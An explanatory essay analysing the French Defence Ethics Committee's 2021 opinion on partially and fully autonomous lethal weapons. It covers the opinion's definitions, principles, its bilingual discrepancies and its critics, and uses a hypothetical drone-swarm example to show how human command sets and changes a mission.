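# The French Defence Ethics Committee's 2021 opinion on partially autonomous weapons and the means of stopping them

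## What the Defence Ethics Committee was asked and what it published

The Defence Ethics Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense) advised the French defence minister in its 44-page *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems*, dated 29 April 2021. The opinion concerns weapons in which software takes over some of the steps that lead to a killing, such as identifying a target, classifying it or opening fire. The Committee concluded that France should refuse fully autonomous lethal weapons (LAWS in the English text, SALA in French), which could change their own operating rules and act without any commander assessing the situation. It accepted partially autonomous ones (PALWS in English, SALIA in French), to which a commander assigns tasks within limits of time and space, provided that human command stays intact and safeguards keep the weapon inside its limits.

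Most of the opinion deals with partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS), although the minister had asked about "autonomous lethal weapon systems". The government had already decided its position on the latter. The open questions were how much a commander could delegate to a machine short of full autonomy, and what would restrain the machine.

### A committee inside the ministry

Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, announced an ethics committee in April 2019, when she presented the ministry's strategy on artificial intelligence. The ministère des Armées' *Arrêté ARM/SGA/DAJ/D2P/BDOD portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019) formally created the committee on 17 July. Parly named its 18 members that December, according to her launch speech (ministère des Armées, 2020). She presided over the launch on 10 January 2020, according to the ministère des Armées'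 newsletter *ActuDéfense* (2020), which says the committee's task is to contribute to thinking on ethical questions in defence, notably those that emerging technologies raise. Her request for an opinion on autonomous weapons is dated the same day.

Under its founding order, the Committee meets in closed session and needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum. It sends its opinions to the minister, who decides whether to publish them. Its role is purely advisory, and it cannot approve a weapon or block a purchase.

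Bernard Pêcheur has chaired the Committee from the start, according to the ministère des Armées' *Liste des membres du comité d'éthique de la défense*. He is a retired section president of the Conseil d'État, which is France's highest administrative court and also advises the government on legal matters. His vice-chair in 2021 was General Henri Bentégeat, a former chief of the defence staff. Seven of the 18 members who signed off the opinion were serving or retired officers, counting a military procurement engineer and a legal commissioner, and three more held posts in the ministry or its strategic research institute. The others included four academics (one of them a neurologist, another a historian), an engineer from the national aerospace laboratory and the president of a banking group.

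The committee's members knew how France buys and commands its weapons. Most had made their careers in the institution whose weapons they were discussing, and the membership list includes nobody from a humanitarian organisation or the campaign against "killer robots". The opinion is therefore best read as the defence establishment's own account of where its limits lie, produced with some outside help, though this doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

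Autonomy in weapons was one of the Committee's two early assignments. In January 2020 Parly also assigned it the topic of the "augmented soldier", according to the ministère des Armées. The Committee finished that work first, and the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2020) records Pêcheur presenting it to deputies on 9 December.

### The position France already held

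President Emmanuel Macron had told the magazine *Wired* in March 2018 that he opposed letting machines decide to kill, because somebody must always answer for that decision. The Defence Ethics Committee cites Parly's speech *Intelligence artificielle et défense* (2019) for the government's formal renunciation of LAWS, and quotes its line "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day". She gave the speech at Saclay, near Paris, on 5 April.

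French diplomats set out their definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva on 20 and 21 August 2019, at a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. France asked other states not to confuse LAWS with existing systems that are remotely operated, are automated, or use artificial intelligence to help a human decide. In France's view, LAWS should mean "fully autonomous systems" that could define or alter the framework of their own mission without human validation, and could use lethal force without any form of human control or oversight.

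Very little falls under that definition. The Committee notes that it describes an extreme degree of autonomy, with no subordination or human control at all, and that France spoke of systems that "do not yet exist". An army that renounces such weapons gives up almost nothing today, because a weapon that nobody can direct is of doubtful use to its owner.

Parliament used a wider definition. Fabien Gouttefarde and Claude de Ganay, two members of the National Assembly, reported on LAWS in July 2020 after a fact-finding mission. As the Defence Ethics Committee quotes them, they found two types of definition. Non-governmental organisations mostly favoured broad ones covering every robotic weapon able to kill, even the remotely piloted drones that French troops flew over the Sahel. The major military powers, including France, preferred a restrictive one based on a robot's ability to set its own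 rules. The two deputies defined a LAWS as any weapon system that can select and attack a target in a "changing environment" without human intervention.

The deputies' definition does not require that the weapon be able to alter its mission or that all oversight be absent. The Phalanx, a gun system that the US Navy uses to defend ships at close range, detects, classifies and engages incoming objects without human intervention once the crew has put it into service. It is not a LAWS under the definition France took to Geneva, because it cannot change its own mission. Whether it is one under the deputies' definition seems to depend on what counts as a changing environment. The deputies presumably did not mean to include it, since they also concluded that LAWS did not yet exist. The Committee set out both definitions but adopted neither, and based its own on how roboticists use the word "autonomy".

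### Command, humanitarian law and the Constitution

The Committee's case against fully autonomous lethal weapons (LAWS) and its conditions for partially autonomous ones (PALWS) rest on three ideas that few readers other than French officers would take for granted.

The chain of command runs from the President and the government through the generals to the soldier at the weapon, carrying orders down and reports up. Under French military law, a commander answers fully for the orders he gives, a subordinate answers for carrying them out, and neither may give or execute an order that breaks French or international law. The Defence Ethics Committee says that a partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS) is a thing and can't bear responsibility. If software could open fire on a target that no commander had considered, investigators would find that no one in the chain had made the decision.

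International humanitarian law governs conduct in war. Those who plan and carry out attacks must distinguish combatants from civilians and strike only military objectives. They must use no more force than the mission requires, take precautions, avoid unnecessary suffering, and refrain from an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military advantage. Applying these rules takes judgement. The Committee gives the example of a soldier who faces an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. What the soldier should do depends on the context, the rules of engagement and faint signals from the surroundings, and even trained soldiers do not always respond the same way. It is very hard to program a response to such a case in advance.

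The third idea, which is peculiar to France, is the principle of *nécessaire libre disposition de la force armée*, roughly "the necessary free disposal of the armed forces". It holds that the country's political leaders must be able to use the armed forces as they decide, without obstruction from within them. The principle follows from Articles 5, 15, 20 and 21 of the Constitution, which make the President head of the armed forces, put those forces at the government's disposal and make the prime minister responsible for national defence. The Committee cites two decisions of the Constitutional Council, from November 2014 and February 2015. Both concerned limits on the rights of soldiers, so the Committee extends the principle when it applies it to machines. The extension is understandable, because a program that can rewrite its own mission could take part of the force out of the government's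 control, as a soldier's private commitments could.

The argument from humanitarian law depends on the state of technology. The Committee objects that fully autonomous weapons (LAWS) would give no assurance of compliance, but better machines might one day give some. The arguments from command and from the Constitution don't weaken as accuracy improves. They would rule out even a weapon that never hit a civilian if its software could depart from the mission that command had set. But both arguments leave considerable room for partially autonomous weapons (PALWS), because a weapon can fire without a human pulling the trigger and still be carrying out a mission that a commander defined.

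### What the opinion covers

The Defence Ethics Committee limited its opinion to the army, the navy, the air force, the formations attached to them and joint bodies such as the cyberdefence command. It excluded the national gendarmerie, a police force with military status, and remotely operated systems such as the Reaper drone, where a distant crew does what a crew on board would ordinarily do.

The opinion covers cyber weapons, provided that they can kill. The Committee's examples are an attack on a power station or a hospital, and a computer attack that diverts someone else's lethal weapon. Cyber weapons are included because the Committee has a broad notion of a weapon system, in which "ammunition" can be a shell or a piece of software.

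The opinion's most consequential exclusion is "non-lethal decision support systems". The Committee reasons that software that sifts sensor data and proposes targets for an officer to approve is not itself lethal, because a human still makes the critical decision to engage. Such software therefore falls outside the opinion, however much the officer relies on it. Yet in its discussion of PALWS, the Committee warns that soldiers may come to trust a machine blindly and stop questioning its suggestions, a danger that applies at least as well to a targeting aid. It justified the exclusion by saying that mixing the subjects would bring no benefit and that it could return to decision support later. Parly gave it an opportunity to do so on 18 January 2021, before the opinion on weapons was published, when she asked for a separate opinion on the digital environment of combatants.

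The Committee studied the legal texts, read the literature and heard experts, then drew up a grid of questions for political and military leaders to apply themselves. It declined to judge individual weapons, such as particular French drones or missiles.

### Principles, guidelines and guarantees

The opinion has three parts, covering definitions, the reasons for and risks of using PALWS, and safeguards. Across these parts, it sets out six guiding principles, numbered P1 to P6. P1 links the whole question to the special constitutional, legal and ethical position of the armed forces. P2 makes human responsibility a principle without exception. P3 rejects the use, manufacture and export of LAWS. P4 calls for continued research, partly so that France can defend itself if an enemy state or terrorist group uses LAWS. P5 bases the distinction between LAWS and PALWS on safeguards as well as proper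 use. Under P6, any future ban on LAWS should exclude PALWS if human command is preserved.

Below the principles, the opinion sets out 25 guidelines, numbered G1 to G25 (R1 to R25 in French). One is on method, two are on research, eight on use, nine on design and five on training.

The Defence Ethics Committee lists the expected benefits of PALWS as "5 Ps": performance, precision, pertinence, protection and permanence, the last meaning the ability to stay in an area for a long time. Against the risks it sets five guarantees, the "5 Cs":

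- command, which means keeping a chain of responsibility, command and internal control;
- risk control, through risk analysis, technical and operational validation, and systematic feedback;
- compliance, through legal checks at the right moments in the weapon's life;
- competence, through training for soldiers and awareness among the authorities;
- confidence, which covers the formal technical qualification of critical automated functions, control over the hardware and software, and a formal chain of responsibilities.

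The Committee says France should contemplate designing or using partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS) only if all five guarantees are met. This is a strict condition, but the Committee does not name anyone to certify that a given weapon meets it, and it words the guidelines under the guarantees as recommendations.

### The French and English texts

The opinion exists in English and in French, and the two versions do not always match. The French version is the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021). Some differences are harmless. The English version calls the US Navy "the US Marine". It also says the Committee was "established" on 10 January 2020, while the French says it took office (*installé*) that day. The order that created the Committee had been issued six months earlier. The English version uses "competence"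 where the French has *connaissance*, or knowledge.

Other differences between the English and French texts concern control. In paragraph 67, the English accepts PALWS because their autonomy is limited "and" their use remains under the chain of command. The French has "or", so either reason would seem to be enough. This difference shouldn't be given too much weight, since the formal definition in both languages requires limits and safeguards together. The two versions of paragraph 120 are harder to reconcile. In the French, studying these weapons function by function makes it possible to trace potential *transgressions* of ethical principles. In the English, it serves to outline "possible acceptable departures" from them, and "acceptable" has no counterpart in the French.

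## The line between fully and partially autonomous weapons

The opinion rests on two definitions in its paragraph 52, one of fully autonomous lethal weapons (LAWS) and one of partially autonomous lethal weapons (PALWS). The Defence Ethics Committee based both on what roboticists mean by autonomy, which is much less demanding than the philosophical idea that autonomous people set their own rules. In robotics, an object has "decision-making autonomy" if it can work independently of other agents, human or mechanical, by computing and carrying out non-trivial actions in a changing environment, while keeping to the specifications that people wrote for it.

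### What makes a weapon a LAWS

The Defence Ethics Committee considers a lethal weapon a LAWS if its makers programmed it to be able both to change its own operating rules beyond the framework of use set for it, particularly the rules on engaging targets, and to compute decisions and act on them without any assessment of the situation by human command. In French staff work, "situation assessment" means the commander's reasoning through all the factors that affect the military situation before deciding what to do.

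A weapon must have both abilities to count as a LAWS. A gun that fires at whatever crosses a line isn't a LAWS if its rules are fixed, even if no officer is watching. A weapon whose software drafts new rules of engagement and waits for an officer to approve them isn't one either. The French text links the two abilities more closely than the English does. In the French, the weapon uses *cette programmation*, meaning the capacity to change its rules, to compute a decision that no commander has considered.

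The definition is based on what a weapon can do, regardless of whether its users allow it. Read literally, it would classify a missile with a mode for changing its own rules as a LAWS, even if the navy that bought it ordered crews never to switch that mode on.

The Defence Ethics Committee notes that some experts call a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, because a human must have made the modification possible and so must have programmed it. The Committee reasons similarly. Autonomy depends on automation, automation depends on software, and people write the software, including any rule that allows the machine to disregard the other rules. On this account, a weapon is a LAWS only if someone designs it that way, and a ministry can tell its designers not to.

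### What makes a weapon a PALWS

The definition of a PALWS is longer, and much of it is about the commander. According to the Defence Ethics Committee, a PALWS is a lethal weapon with automation and software that meets these conditions:

- command can assign tasks to it after assessing the situation, and under its own responsibility;
- the tasks relate to critical functions such as identification, classification, interception and engagement;
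- command assigns them within limits of time and space, and under conditions;
- the weapon has technical safeguards or intrinsic characteristics that prevent failures, misuse and the abandonment by command of two duties, situation assessment and reporting.

The word "engagement" matters because a partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS) may open fire without anyone approving the particular shot, as long as a commander has considered the situation beforehand and set the limits. The Committee seems less sure of this later. In paragraph 122, it says it is "fair to wonder" whether targeting and opening fire are special functions that may or may not be assigned to a PALWS, and it leaves the answer to a risk analysis.

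The definition gives no figures for the limits of time and space, so a commander can satisfy it by confining a weapon to one valley for an hour or to a whole sea for a month. If the limits are very wide, the situation in which the weapon eventually fires may bear little resemblance to the one the commander assessed.

The safeguards have to restrain the commander as well as the machine. The Comité d'éthique de la défense says the weapon's design should stop command from giving up its situation assessment and reporting "duties" (*prérogatives* in the French text). This is an unusual requirement for a weapon. A rifle's safety catch, for example, prevents accidental firing but doesn't make an officer think before giving the order.

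The two definitions leave a gap. A weapon with fixed rules and no meaningful safeguards is not a LAWS, because it cannot change its rules. Nor is it a PALWS, which has safeguards by definition. If it performs critical functions, it is also hard to call merely automated. In principle P3, the Committee rejects only LAWS, so on the definitions alone nothing expressly rules this weapon out.

### The joint staff's scale

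The CICDE, the French forces' joint centre for concepts, doctrine and experimentation, already had a four-level scale for grading autonomy, which the Defence Ethics Committee reproduces in an appendix.

| CICDE level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | Has no crew on board; some functions, such as flight control, may be automatic | A distant crew performs all the tasks that a crew on board would |
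| Supervised | Performs basic tasks: navigation, observation, situational awareness and aiming | An operator watches constantly and decides the high-level tasks, including target designation and weapon engagement |
| Semi-autonomous | Performs basic and high-level tasks according to initial programming that it cannot alter | People design and program it, set its rules and define its mission, usually in advance |
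| Fully autonomous | Carries out its mission, potentially outside its initial programming, which can change without human intervention | People activate it, and have no authority over it afterwards |

The largest step on this scale is probably from supervised to semi-autonomous, where the machine takes over designating targets and using weapons from the operator. Most PALWS belong at the semi-autonomous level, where the CICDE requires strict limits in space and time for each mission. It also requires mobile systems to have a communication link to the chain of command, with rules for what happens if the link fails.

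At the top of the scale, the CICDE describes a system that has no relationship of subordination to the chain of command and "cannot therefore be controlled or deactivated". The "therefore" is questionable, because subordination concerns authority, while deactivation depends on whether somebody has a working switch. Engineers could fit one to a weapon that otherwise ran its own mission.

The Defence Ethics Committee left this requirement out of its own definition, so its LAWS category is somewhat wider than the CICDE's top level. A drone that can rewrite its rules of engagement and attack accordingly, but that its owner can switch off by radio, is a LAWS under paragraph 52. It fits nowhere on the CICDE's scale, because the owner's control rules out full autonomy and the drone's ability to change its own rules rules out semi-autonomy. The definitions of less autonomous weapons also differ.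 The CICDE's semi-autonomous system never alters its programming without human intervention, whereas the Committee accepts that a PALWS may carry learning software capable of changing its rules during a mission. For the Committee, then, a change of rules makes a weapon a LAWS only if it takes the weapon outside its framework.

### Why the Committee rejects LAWS

The Defence Ethics Committee refuses LAWS on grounds of command, the Constitution, humanitarian law and military ethics. Under military ethics, French soldiers commit themselves to honour, dignity, the controlled use of force and humanity. The Committee thinks that giving a machine the task of opening fire could cause an identity crisis in the armed forces or even a collapse of cohesion, and that French citizens might withdraw their support from operations fought this way.

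If the problem is a machine opening fire, this argument also counts against PALWS, which may do the same. The Committee responds only by stating, in paragraph 72, that assigning certain functions to a PALWS is not in itself contrary to military honour or to the dignity of soldiers. Presumably it means that a soldier can regard a shot as the army's own if an officer set its limits. That may be right, but it is a claim about how soldiers feel, and the Committee cites no survey or testimony to support it. A few pages later, it concedes that French soldiers might object to PALWS too.

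The French Committee's argument concerns the soldier's dignity, whereas the argument from dignity in the wider debate usually concerns the people whom the weapon kills. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) describes the usual argument as holding that a machine's decision to kill violates the target's dignity, however sophisticated the machine is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is similarly concerned about sensors, software and machines replacing human decisions over life and death. If the Committee had adopted this argument, it would have had great difficulty accepting any PALWS that engages people. It based its objection on the soldier's honour and the commander's authority instead, so it could reject LAWS and still accept nearly all weapons with less autonomy.

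### The exception for research

In P3, the Defence Ethics Committee rejects the use, manufacture and export of LAWS, but not research, which it asks France to continue in P4. It gives three reasons: France should be able to defend itself against LAWS in hostile hands, avoid falling behind in science and technology, and be able to counter an enemy's development of LAWS. The English text calls hostile use of LAWS "likely", while the French text is more guarded and calls it "not improbable".

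Two guidelines put P4 into practice. Under G2, France should keep monitoring definitions, the positions of governments and others, and emerging technologies, so that it can compare them with its own view. Under G3, it should research ways for French forces to neutralise enemy LAWS and PALWS "without using LAWS ourselves".

The Defence Ethics Committee wants a strict ethical framework and compliance checks around the research, to prevent a gradual slide towards weapons that might escape human control. But it does not define where research ends and manufacture begins. Engineers who wanted to test a defence against a rule-changing drone, for example, would need something that behaves like one. Building a single example for a test range might count as research under G3 or as manufacture under P3.

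### What PALWS are for

The Defence Ethics Committee accepts PALWS because it expects five benefits from them.

The Committee writes most about performance, by which it chiefly means speed. Officers describe combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the side that completes the loop faster has the advantage. Missiles flying at more than five times the speed of sound would leave defenders very little time. The Committee cites a forecast by the state secretariat for defence and security that such missiles would be mature by 2030. It says defenders would also have very little time against some computer attacks, or against a swarm of small armed drones sent to overwhelm a base. It also wants French forces to cover areas as vast as the Sahel and to keep pace with their allies.

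Pertinence covers both handling more sensor data than soldiers can absorb and penetrating heavily defended areas. Precision would come from software that weighs more parameters when it identifies a target or estimates collateral damage, and from sparing soldiers fatigue and stress. For protection, the Committee imagines robots that clear routes of improvised bombs, enter contaminated ground or guard a base round the clock. Permanence would come from machines that can keep working longer than soldiers, which also suits them to tedious, dangerous or dirty tasks.

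French army researchers later reasoned along the same lines. CREC's *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (2022) lists reaction speed first among the reasons armies have gradually handed decisions and actions to machines that no operator directly controls. It describes fighting off very fast attacks, which may strike several places at once, as far beyond what people can perceive and think through.

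Speed is the strongest of the five arguments, but also the hardest to reconcile with a doctrine of human command, because removing a person from the moment of firing is what saves the time. The argument from precision is weaker, since the Committee writes that autonomy "could" improve strikes but cites no trial in which it did.

None of the five benefits depends on the limits that separate a PALWS from a LAWS. A weapon that could rewrite its own rules would presumably react as fast as a PALWS and stay on station as long, and it might do better against an enemy who had learned the original rules. So only the objections to LAWS support stopping at PALWS, and a commander under pressure might have a reason to go beyond PALWS.

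### Why good use is not enough

In paragraph 55, the Defence Ethics Committee says that a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is likely to contain software that, by design, can change its decision rules and exceed the mission's limits of space and time, which the Committee also calls the specifications. The Committee concedes that it is "not possible to rule out" exceptional cases in which exceeding the specifications would bring an operational advantage and command would find that acceptable.

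A commander might send armed drones to attack launchers in one valley before noon. If the launchers moved to the next valley at five to twelve and jamming had cut the radio link, only drones that could extend their own area and deadline would destroy them. A commander who foresaw this might well want software that allowed such extensions, and might sincerely promise to use it only in emergencies.

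If a partially autonomous weapon (PALWS) differed from a fully autonomous one (LAWS) only in how people used it, the only barrier between them would be a promise about its use, which would be weakest when breaking it offered the greatest advantage. The Committee therefore concludes that the distinction must rest on safeguards, such as devices, technical qualification and certification (formal demonstrations that the system does what its specification requires), and measures intrinsic to the design. Under its principle P5, LAWS and PALWS differ in nature because of the place of humans in certain critical functions, but the distinction "cannot hinge solely on proper human use of the system".

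Paragraph 55 contains the best reasoning in the opinion, because it doesn't assume that the danger comes from the machine. Most of the Committee's case against LAWS is that they would take decisions away from command, but this paragraph considers a command that chooses to give up decisions because doing so would help it win.

How firm the line is depends on the kind of safeguard that maintains it. An intrinsic design measure, such as leaving out the rule-changing code, holds regardless of what the commander wants. Certification holds only while people respect the certificate. An organisational rule, such as requiring two officers to approve a change, can be withdrawn as quickly as it was introduced. The same drone with the same software might then be a PALWS one day and a LAWS the next, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two differ in nature.

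The English and French texts leave unclear whether organisational safeguards alone are enough for a weapon to qualify as a PALWS. In P5, the required safeguards are "technical and organisational" in English but "technical or organisational" in French. Paragraph 55 uses "or" in both languages. However, the definition of a PALWS in paragraph 52 mentions only technical safeguards and intrinsic characteristics. The definition should probably prevail, which also fits the argument of paragraph 55. A weapon kept within limits only by its owner's rules would then not qualify as a PALWS.

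P5 helps classify a weapon that has fixed rules but no safeguards. If the distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons depends on safeguards, a ministry has to add them before it can call this weapon a partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS).

### Four weapons on the scale

The Defence Ethics Committee treats an underwater mine that detects a warship as an automated weapon, not a PALWS, because it has one main sensor and one main reaction. The Committee treats a proximity fuze on an air-to-air missile in the same way. So none of the guidelines on PALWS applies to the mine, even though it may stay in place for years and then kill with no human decision at the time. A mine that compared the sound of each passing ship with a library of recordings before exploding would be harder to categorize, because it would be performing classification, which the Committee lists among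 the critical functions.

The sources disagree about how to classify the Phalanx, the American gun that defends ships at close range. The Defence Ethics Committee never says outright whether it is a PALWS, but two passages suggest that it is. The Committee describes the gun while discussing who would be responsible after an incident with a PALWS, and observes that blame would be harder to assign if the gun shot down a harmless aircraft than if somebody had first decided to fire. In paragraph 120, it gives the self-protection of ship combat systems as an advantage of PALWS.

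Jeangène Vilmer, a member of the Committee, drew the line elsewhere. His *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2021) puts "some air defense systems" with mines among automated weapons, because they react in the same way each time their sensors detect an object and their environment doesn't change. He does not name the Phalanx, but the description seems to fit it. For him, autonomy involves an ability to learn and adjust, whereas the roboticists' definition that the Committee adopted requires non-trivial computed actions in a changing environment, but not learning. By that definition the Phalanx is better described as a PALWS, because it sorts incoming objects and engages some of them, within limits that the crew accepts by switching it on. The guidelines on mission limits, human control and risk analysis apply to the gun if it is a PALWS, but not if it is merely automated.

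A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. Jeangène Vilmer lists two of them, the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, among the existing weapons that "could be categorized as PALWS", along with the American drone warship Sea Hunter. The Committee's opinion names none of these. His list is based on what the machines can do, but the definition also requires command. A munition that searches one sector for forty minutes under an officer's orders, with safeguards that keep it there, is a PALWS, but it would lack the required command if the army using it launched it and then stopped supervising it. Some loitering munitions might not be autonomous enough to count as PALWS. One that dived at any radar signal of a certain type would be reacting to a single stimulus in a single way, much like a mine.

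A drone that rewrites its target list comes closest to a LAWS, and whether it is one depends on what it adds and whether it asks first. An officer might order a drone to destroy air-defence radars in a given area before nightfall. If the drone finds a fourth radar after destroying three, it is still carrying out its orders, and it is a PALWS. If its software adds command vehicles to the list and asks the officer for permission, it is still a PALWS. If it attacks them without asking, it is a LAWS, because it has changed its rules on engaging targets, gone beyond its framework and acted on a decision that no commander assessed.

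The case is harder if the officer orders the drone to destroy anything of military value in the area. The software can then keep rewriting its target list without leaving the framework, because the framework already includes everything it might add. Under the wording of paragraph 52, this drone is a PALWS, though it behaves like the LAWS in the previous case. Other rules might still prevent its use. Such a vague order would be hard to reconcile with the commander's duty to assess the situation, and humanitarian law would still require the attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But the definition itself does not set out how specific a framework must be.

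### Does the definition ban only what nobody wants?

Jeangène Vilmer himself raises the main objection to the Committee's approach and calls it "a legitimate concern". By limiting the term LAWS to fully autonomous weapons, France may have rejected a weapon that nobody ever wanted and thereby legitimised more realistic weapons with less autonomy.

The premise is sound. He himself writes that no one wants a fully autonomous weapon, because it would be unpredictable and therefore militarily useless. The two deputies who reported on LAWS to the Assemblée nationale in 2020 also concluded that a fully autonomous lethal weapon was of no operational interest to the armed forces, but that weapons with more autonomy would undoubtedly appear soon.

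Jeangène Vilmer replies that the Committee intended to add intellectual rigour, not to legitimise any category of weapon. He also says the word "autonomous" misleads people into thinking that a system either is autonomous or isn't, when in practice armies will build autonomy into weapons by degrees. In his view, a separate name for partial autonomy moves the discussion to the weapons that matter, whose legitimacy depends on a number of criteria.

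The part about intention doesn't answer the objection, which is about effect. It is also hard to reconcile with the text, in which the Defence Ethics Committee plainly offers PALWS conditional legitimacy. The heading of its section on PALWS describes them as systems that may prove "necessary and legitimate in certain circumstances". P6 would exempt PALWS under human command from any future ban. The Committee also wanted its analysis to help French leaders take positions abroad and win as much support as possible for those positions.

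The point about degrees is much better, and scholars who dislike narrow definitions would accept most of it. Taddeo and Blanchard compared 12 official definitions from states and international organisations, including a French one from 2016 that required a total absence of human supervision and described weapons that "do not currently exist". They object that such definitions draw attention away from the problems of existing weapons and let governments issue declarations against hypothetical machines while real ones go unaddressed. Systems below the threshold end up in a grey area, or people group them with automatic devices and miss the chance to examine them.

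The 2021 opinion escapes part of this criticism. Its definition of LAWS does not require them to be wholly cut off from command, as the 2016 definition did. More importantly, the PALWS category gives the grey area a name and a set of guidelines, which is close to what Taddeo and Blanchard found missing. But the prohibition still applies only at a very high level of autonomy, starting with weapons that can change their own rules. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition makes that ability optional. Under it, an autonomous weapon need only be able to change its internal state in pursuit of a goal, without another agent's direct intervention, and to identify, select or attack targets.

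The Defence Ethics Committee's appendix reproduces a note acknowledging that the Red Cross regards as "autonomous" some of the weapons that the CICDE calls semi-autonomous, and that the difference matters for classifying "certain weapon systems in service". Under the Red Cross's 2016 definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard reprint, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without human intervention. The Committee describes the Phalanx and similar guns in almost the same words, so the same weapon can be semi-autonomous under the French definition and autonomous under the Red Cross's.

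The choice of definition would affect which weapons a treaty covers. The ICRC has called on states since 2015 to agree international limits on autonomous weapons. Limits based on its definition would cover guns that navies already operate and many of the weapons that France wants to develop. A ban based on France's definition, which P6 calls for, would cover neither.

Other bodies have drawn the line somewhere in between. A November 2022 text of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) defines autonomous weapons as those that attack targets without a human operator's intervention, and excludes remotely controlled systems and automatic ones whose behaviour is entirely predictable. By that definition, the loitering munition is probably an autonomous weapon, and the naval mine is not.

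French campaigners had objected to the government's diplomacy before the Committee existed. In a French-language report, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), then a coalition of 85 organisations, called France's position at the United Nations weak and urged it not to miss its chance to ban these weapons. The report preceded the opinion by more than two years, so it was not a judgement on PALWS. But a campaign that wanted a ban had little to gain from P6, which keeps any ban from covering the weapons that armies are most likely to buy.

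The French strategic think tank FMES (2025) makes a milder criticism. It warns that it is dangerous to confine ethical reflection to totally autonomous killer drones, since even a remotely operated drone raises questions because it puts distance between the operator and the battlefield. This supports Jeangène Vilmer's argument for paying attention to the middle of the range of autonomy, and counts against the Committee's decision to leave remotely operated systems out of its study.

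On balance the objection succeeds against P3 and largely fails against P5. If a weapon must have real safeguards to count as a PALWS, an army that takes the distinction seriously would have to reject some weapons it wants. But people remember the two names more easily than the test that separates them. EGE's *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif*, a later report from the French school of economic warfare, credits the 2021 opinion with consolidating France's position, yet it defines LAWS as weapons that select and engage a target without "sufficient" human intervention. That definition would include many weapons with fixed rules, and it leaves each reader to decide how much intervention is sufficient.

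## Who sets, changes and cancels a mission

The Defence Ethics Committee reserves certain decisions for the chain of command, mostly in guidelines G5 to G11, and leaves the rest to the machine. It does not set a minimum amount of human intervention. Whether a partially autonomous weapon (PALWS) stays under command therefore depends on who makes the reserved decisions and whether the software could make them first.

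Command makes these decisions because, under principle P1, autonomy in lethal weapons can be judged only from the standpoint of the armed forces' special position. An engineer judges a factory robot by whether it works safely, but with a weapon, someone entitled to order the use of force must also have done so.

The Committee also writes that a commander *delegates* a clearly determined part of his authority to a lower commander but only *assigns tasks* to a weapon. An officer who switches on a PALWS keeps all his authority and responsibility.

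The example below, a swarm of small armed drones guarding a base, illustrates the rules. Its details are hypothetical, though the Committee expects that soldiers may one day steer swarms of armed platforms.

### Before the drones take off

The base commander begins by assessing the situation. An armed group nearby has been buying small drones, there is a village south of the fence, and a supply convoy is due at dawn. He then sets an employment framework, which every mission of a PALWS must have under G6. It turns general doctrine into instructions for one night:

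- the objective is to stop small drones that approach the base;
- the swarm operates within two kilometres of the fence, from ten in the evening until six in the morning;
- as a constraint, it never fires over the village;
- under the rules of engagement, it fires only on drones that have come within one kilometre.

The French text of G6 is firmer than the English. In French, the Comité d'éthique de la défense calls it *impératif* that command set this framework, while the English version uses "should". The committee also says in the French text that a PALWS must never be *en service* without such a framework.

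G6 also applies to the weapon's design. The weapon should never be able to depart from its framework unless the chain of command intervenes. Its software may include a function for attacking trucks if only a person can unlock it. If the software can unlock that function by itself, it breaches G6, even if it has never done so and the commander has forbidden it.

### A target outside the framework

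At two in the morning, the drones' cameras pick up a truck that has left the road and is accelerating towards the gate. It may be carrying explosives, or a man may be trying to get his injured son to the base's doctors. The swarm is permitted to fire only at drones, so it cannot fire at the truck in either case.

The useful thing the swarm can do is alert somebody. The definition of a PALWS makes reporting a duty of command, but officers can't report what they don't know. In an appendix of questions for the legal review of new weapons, the Defence Ethics Committee asks whether the machine must notify or consult a soldier at certain points, such as when it meets unexpected events, uncertainty or situations that don't conform to its instructions. This is only a question, and none of the guidelines on use expressly obliges designers to build in such reports, although G7 requires an alert to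 the chain of command and so presupposes them. In the joint staff's description, a semi-autonomous system "may" report some or all of what it processes. That seems too weak for the swarm, because no officer can do anything about the truck without a report of it.

Under G5, only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress. The sensible reading is that the swarm may choose among small drones, because stopping them is its objective, but only an officer may add trucks. The French text uses *objectifs*, which can mean aims as well as targets. The English wording could be read as requiring an officer to approve each switch from one attacking drone to the next, but that would make the swarm pointless and contradict the definition of a PALWS, which lets command assign identification and engagement to the weapon.

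Likewise, only the chain of command may cancel the mission. The Committee can hardly have meant to forbid a weapon from breaking off on its own, for example when smoke blinds its cameras, because its appendix also asks what procedure a weapon must apply when there is doubt about hitting the target or about collateral damage. A literal reading would nevertheless forbid it. An automatic abort is compatible with G5 if command wrote its conditions into the framework, because an officer then made the decision in advance.

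The Committee asks up to which operational stage command should be able to cancel a mission, and leaves the answer to the people who specify each weapon. A circling drone can turn back at any time, but once it is diving at its target, command may have a second left to cancel, and only if the drone has a device that can carry out the order.

G5 requires command to evaluate the consequences after a lethal action. The French verb, *systématiser*, suggests that this should be routine, so an inquiry only after accidents would not be enough. Neither version specifies how soon the evaluation must follow. The timing matters for a swarm, which might engage thirty drones in a minute. If the software mistook the first one for a threat, it could repeat the mistake many times before a late evaluation revealed it.

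### Changing the framework in an emergency

The duty officer now has a few seconds to respond to the report about the truck. In paragraph 117, the Defence Ethics Committee recognises that a weapon which adapts quickly gives commanders an advantage in an emergency, but may also lead them to depart from doctrine. To address this, the committee states in G7 that the chain of command must be alerted and must explicitly validate any new employment framework.

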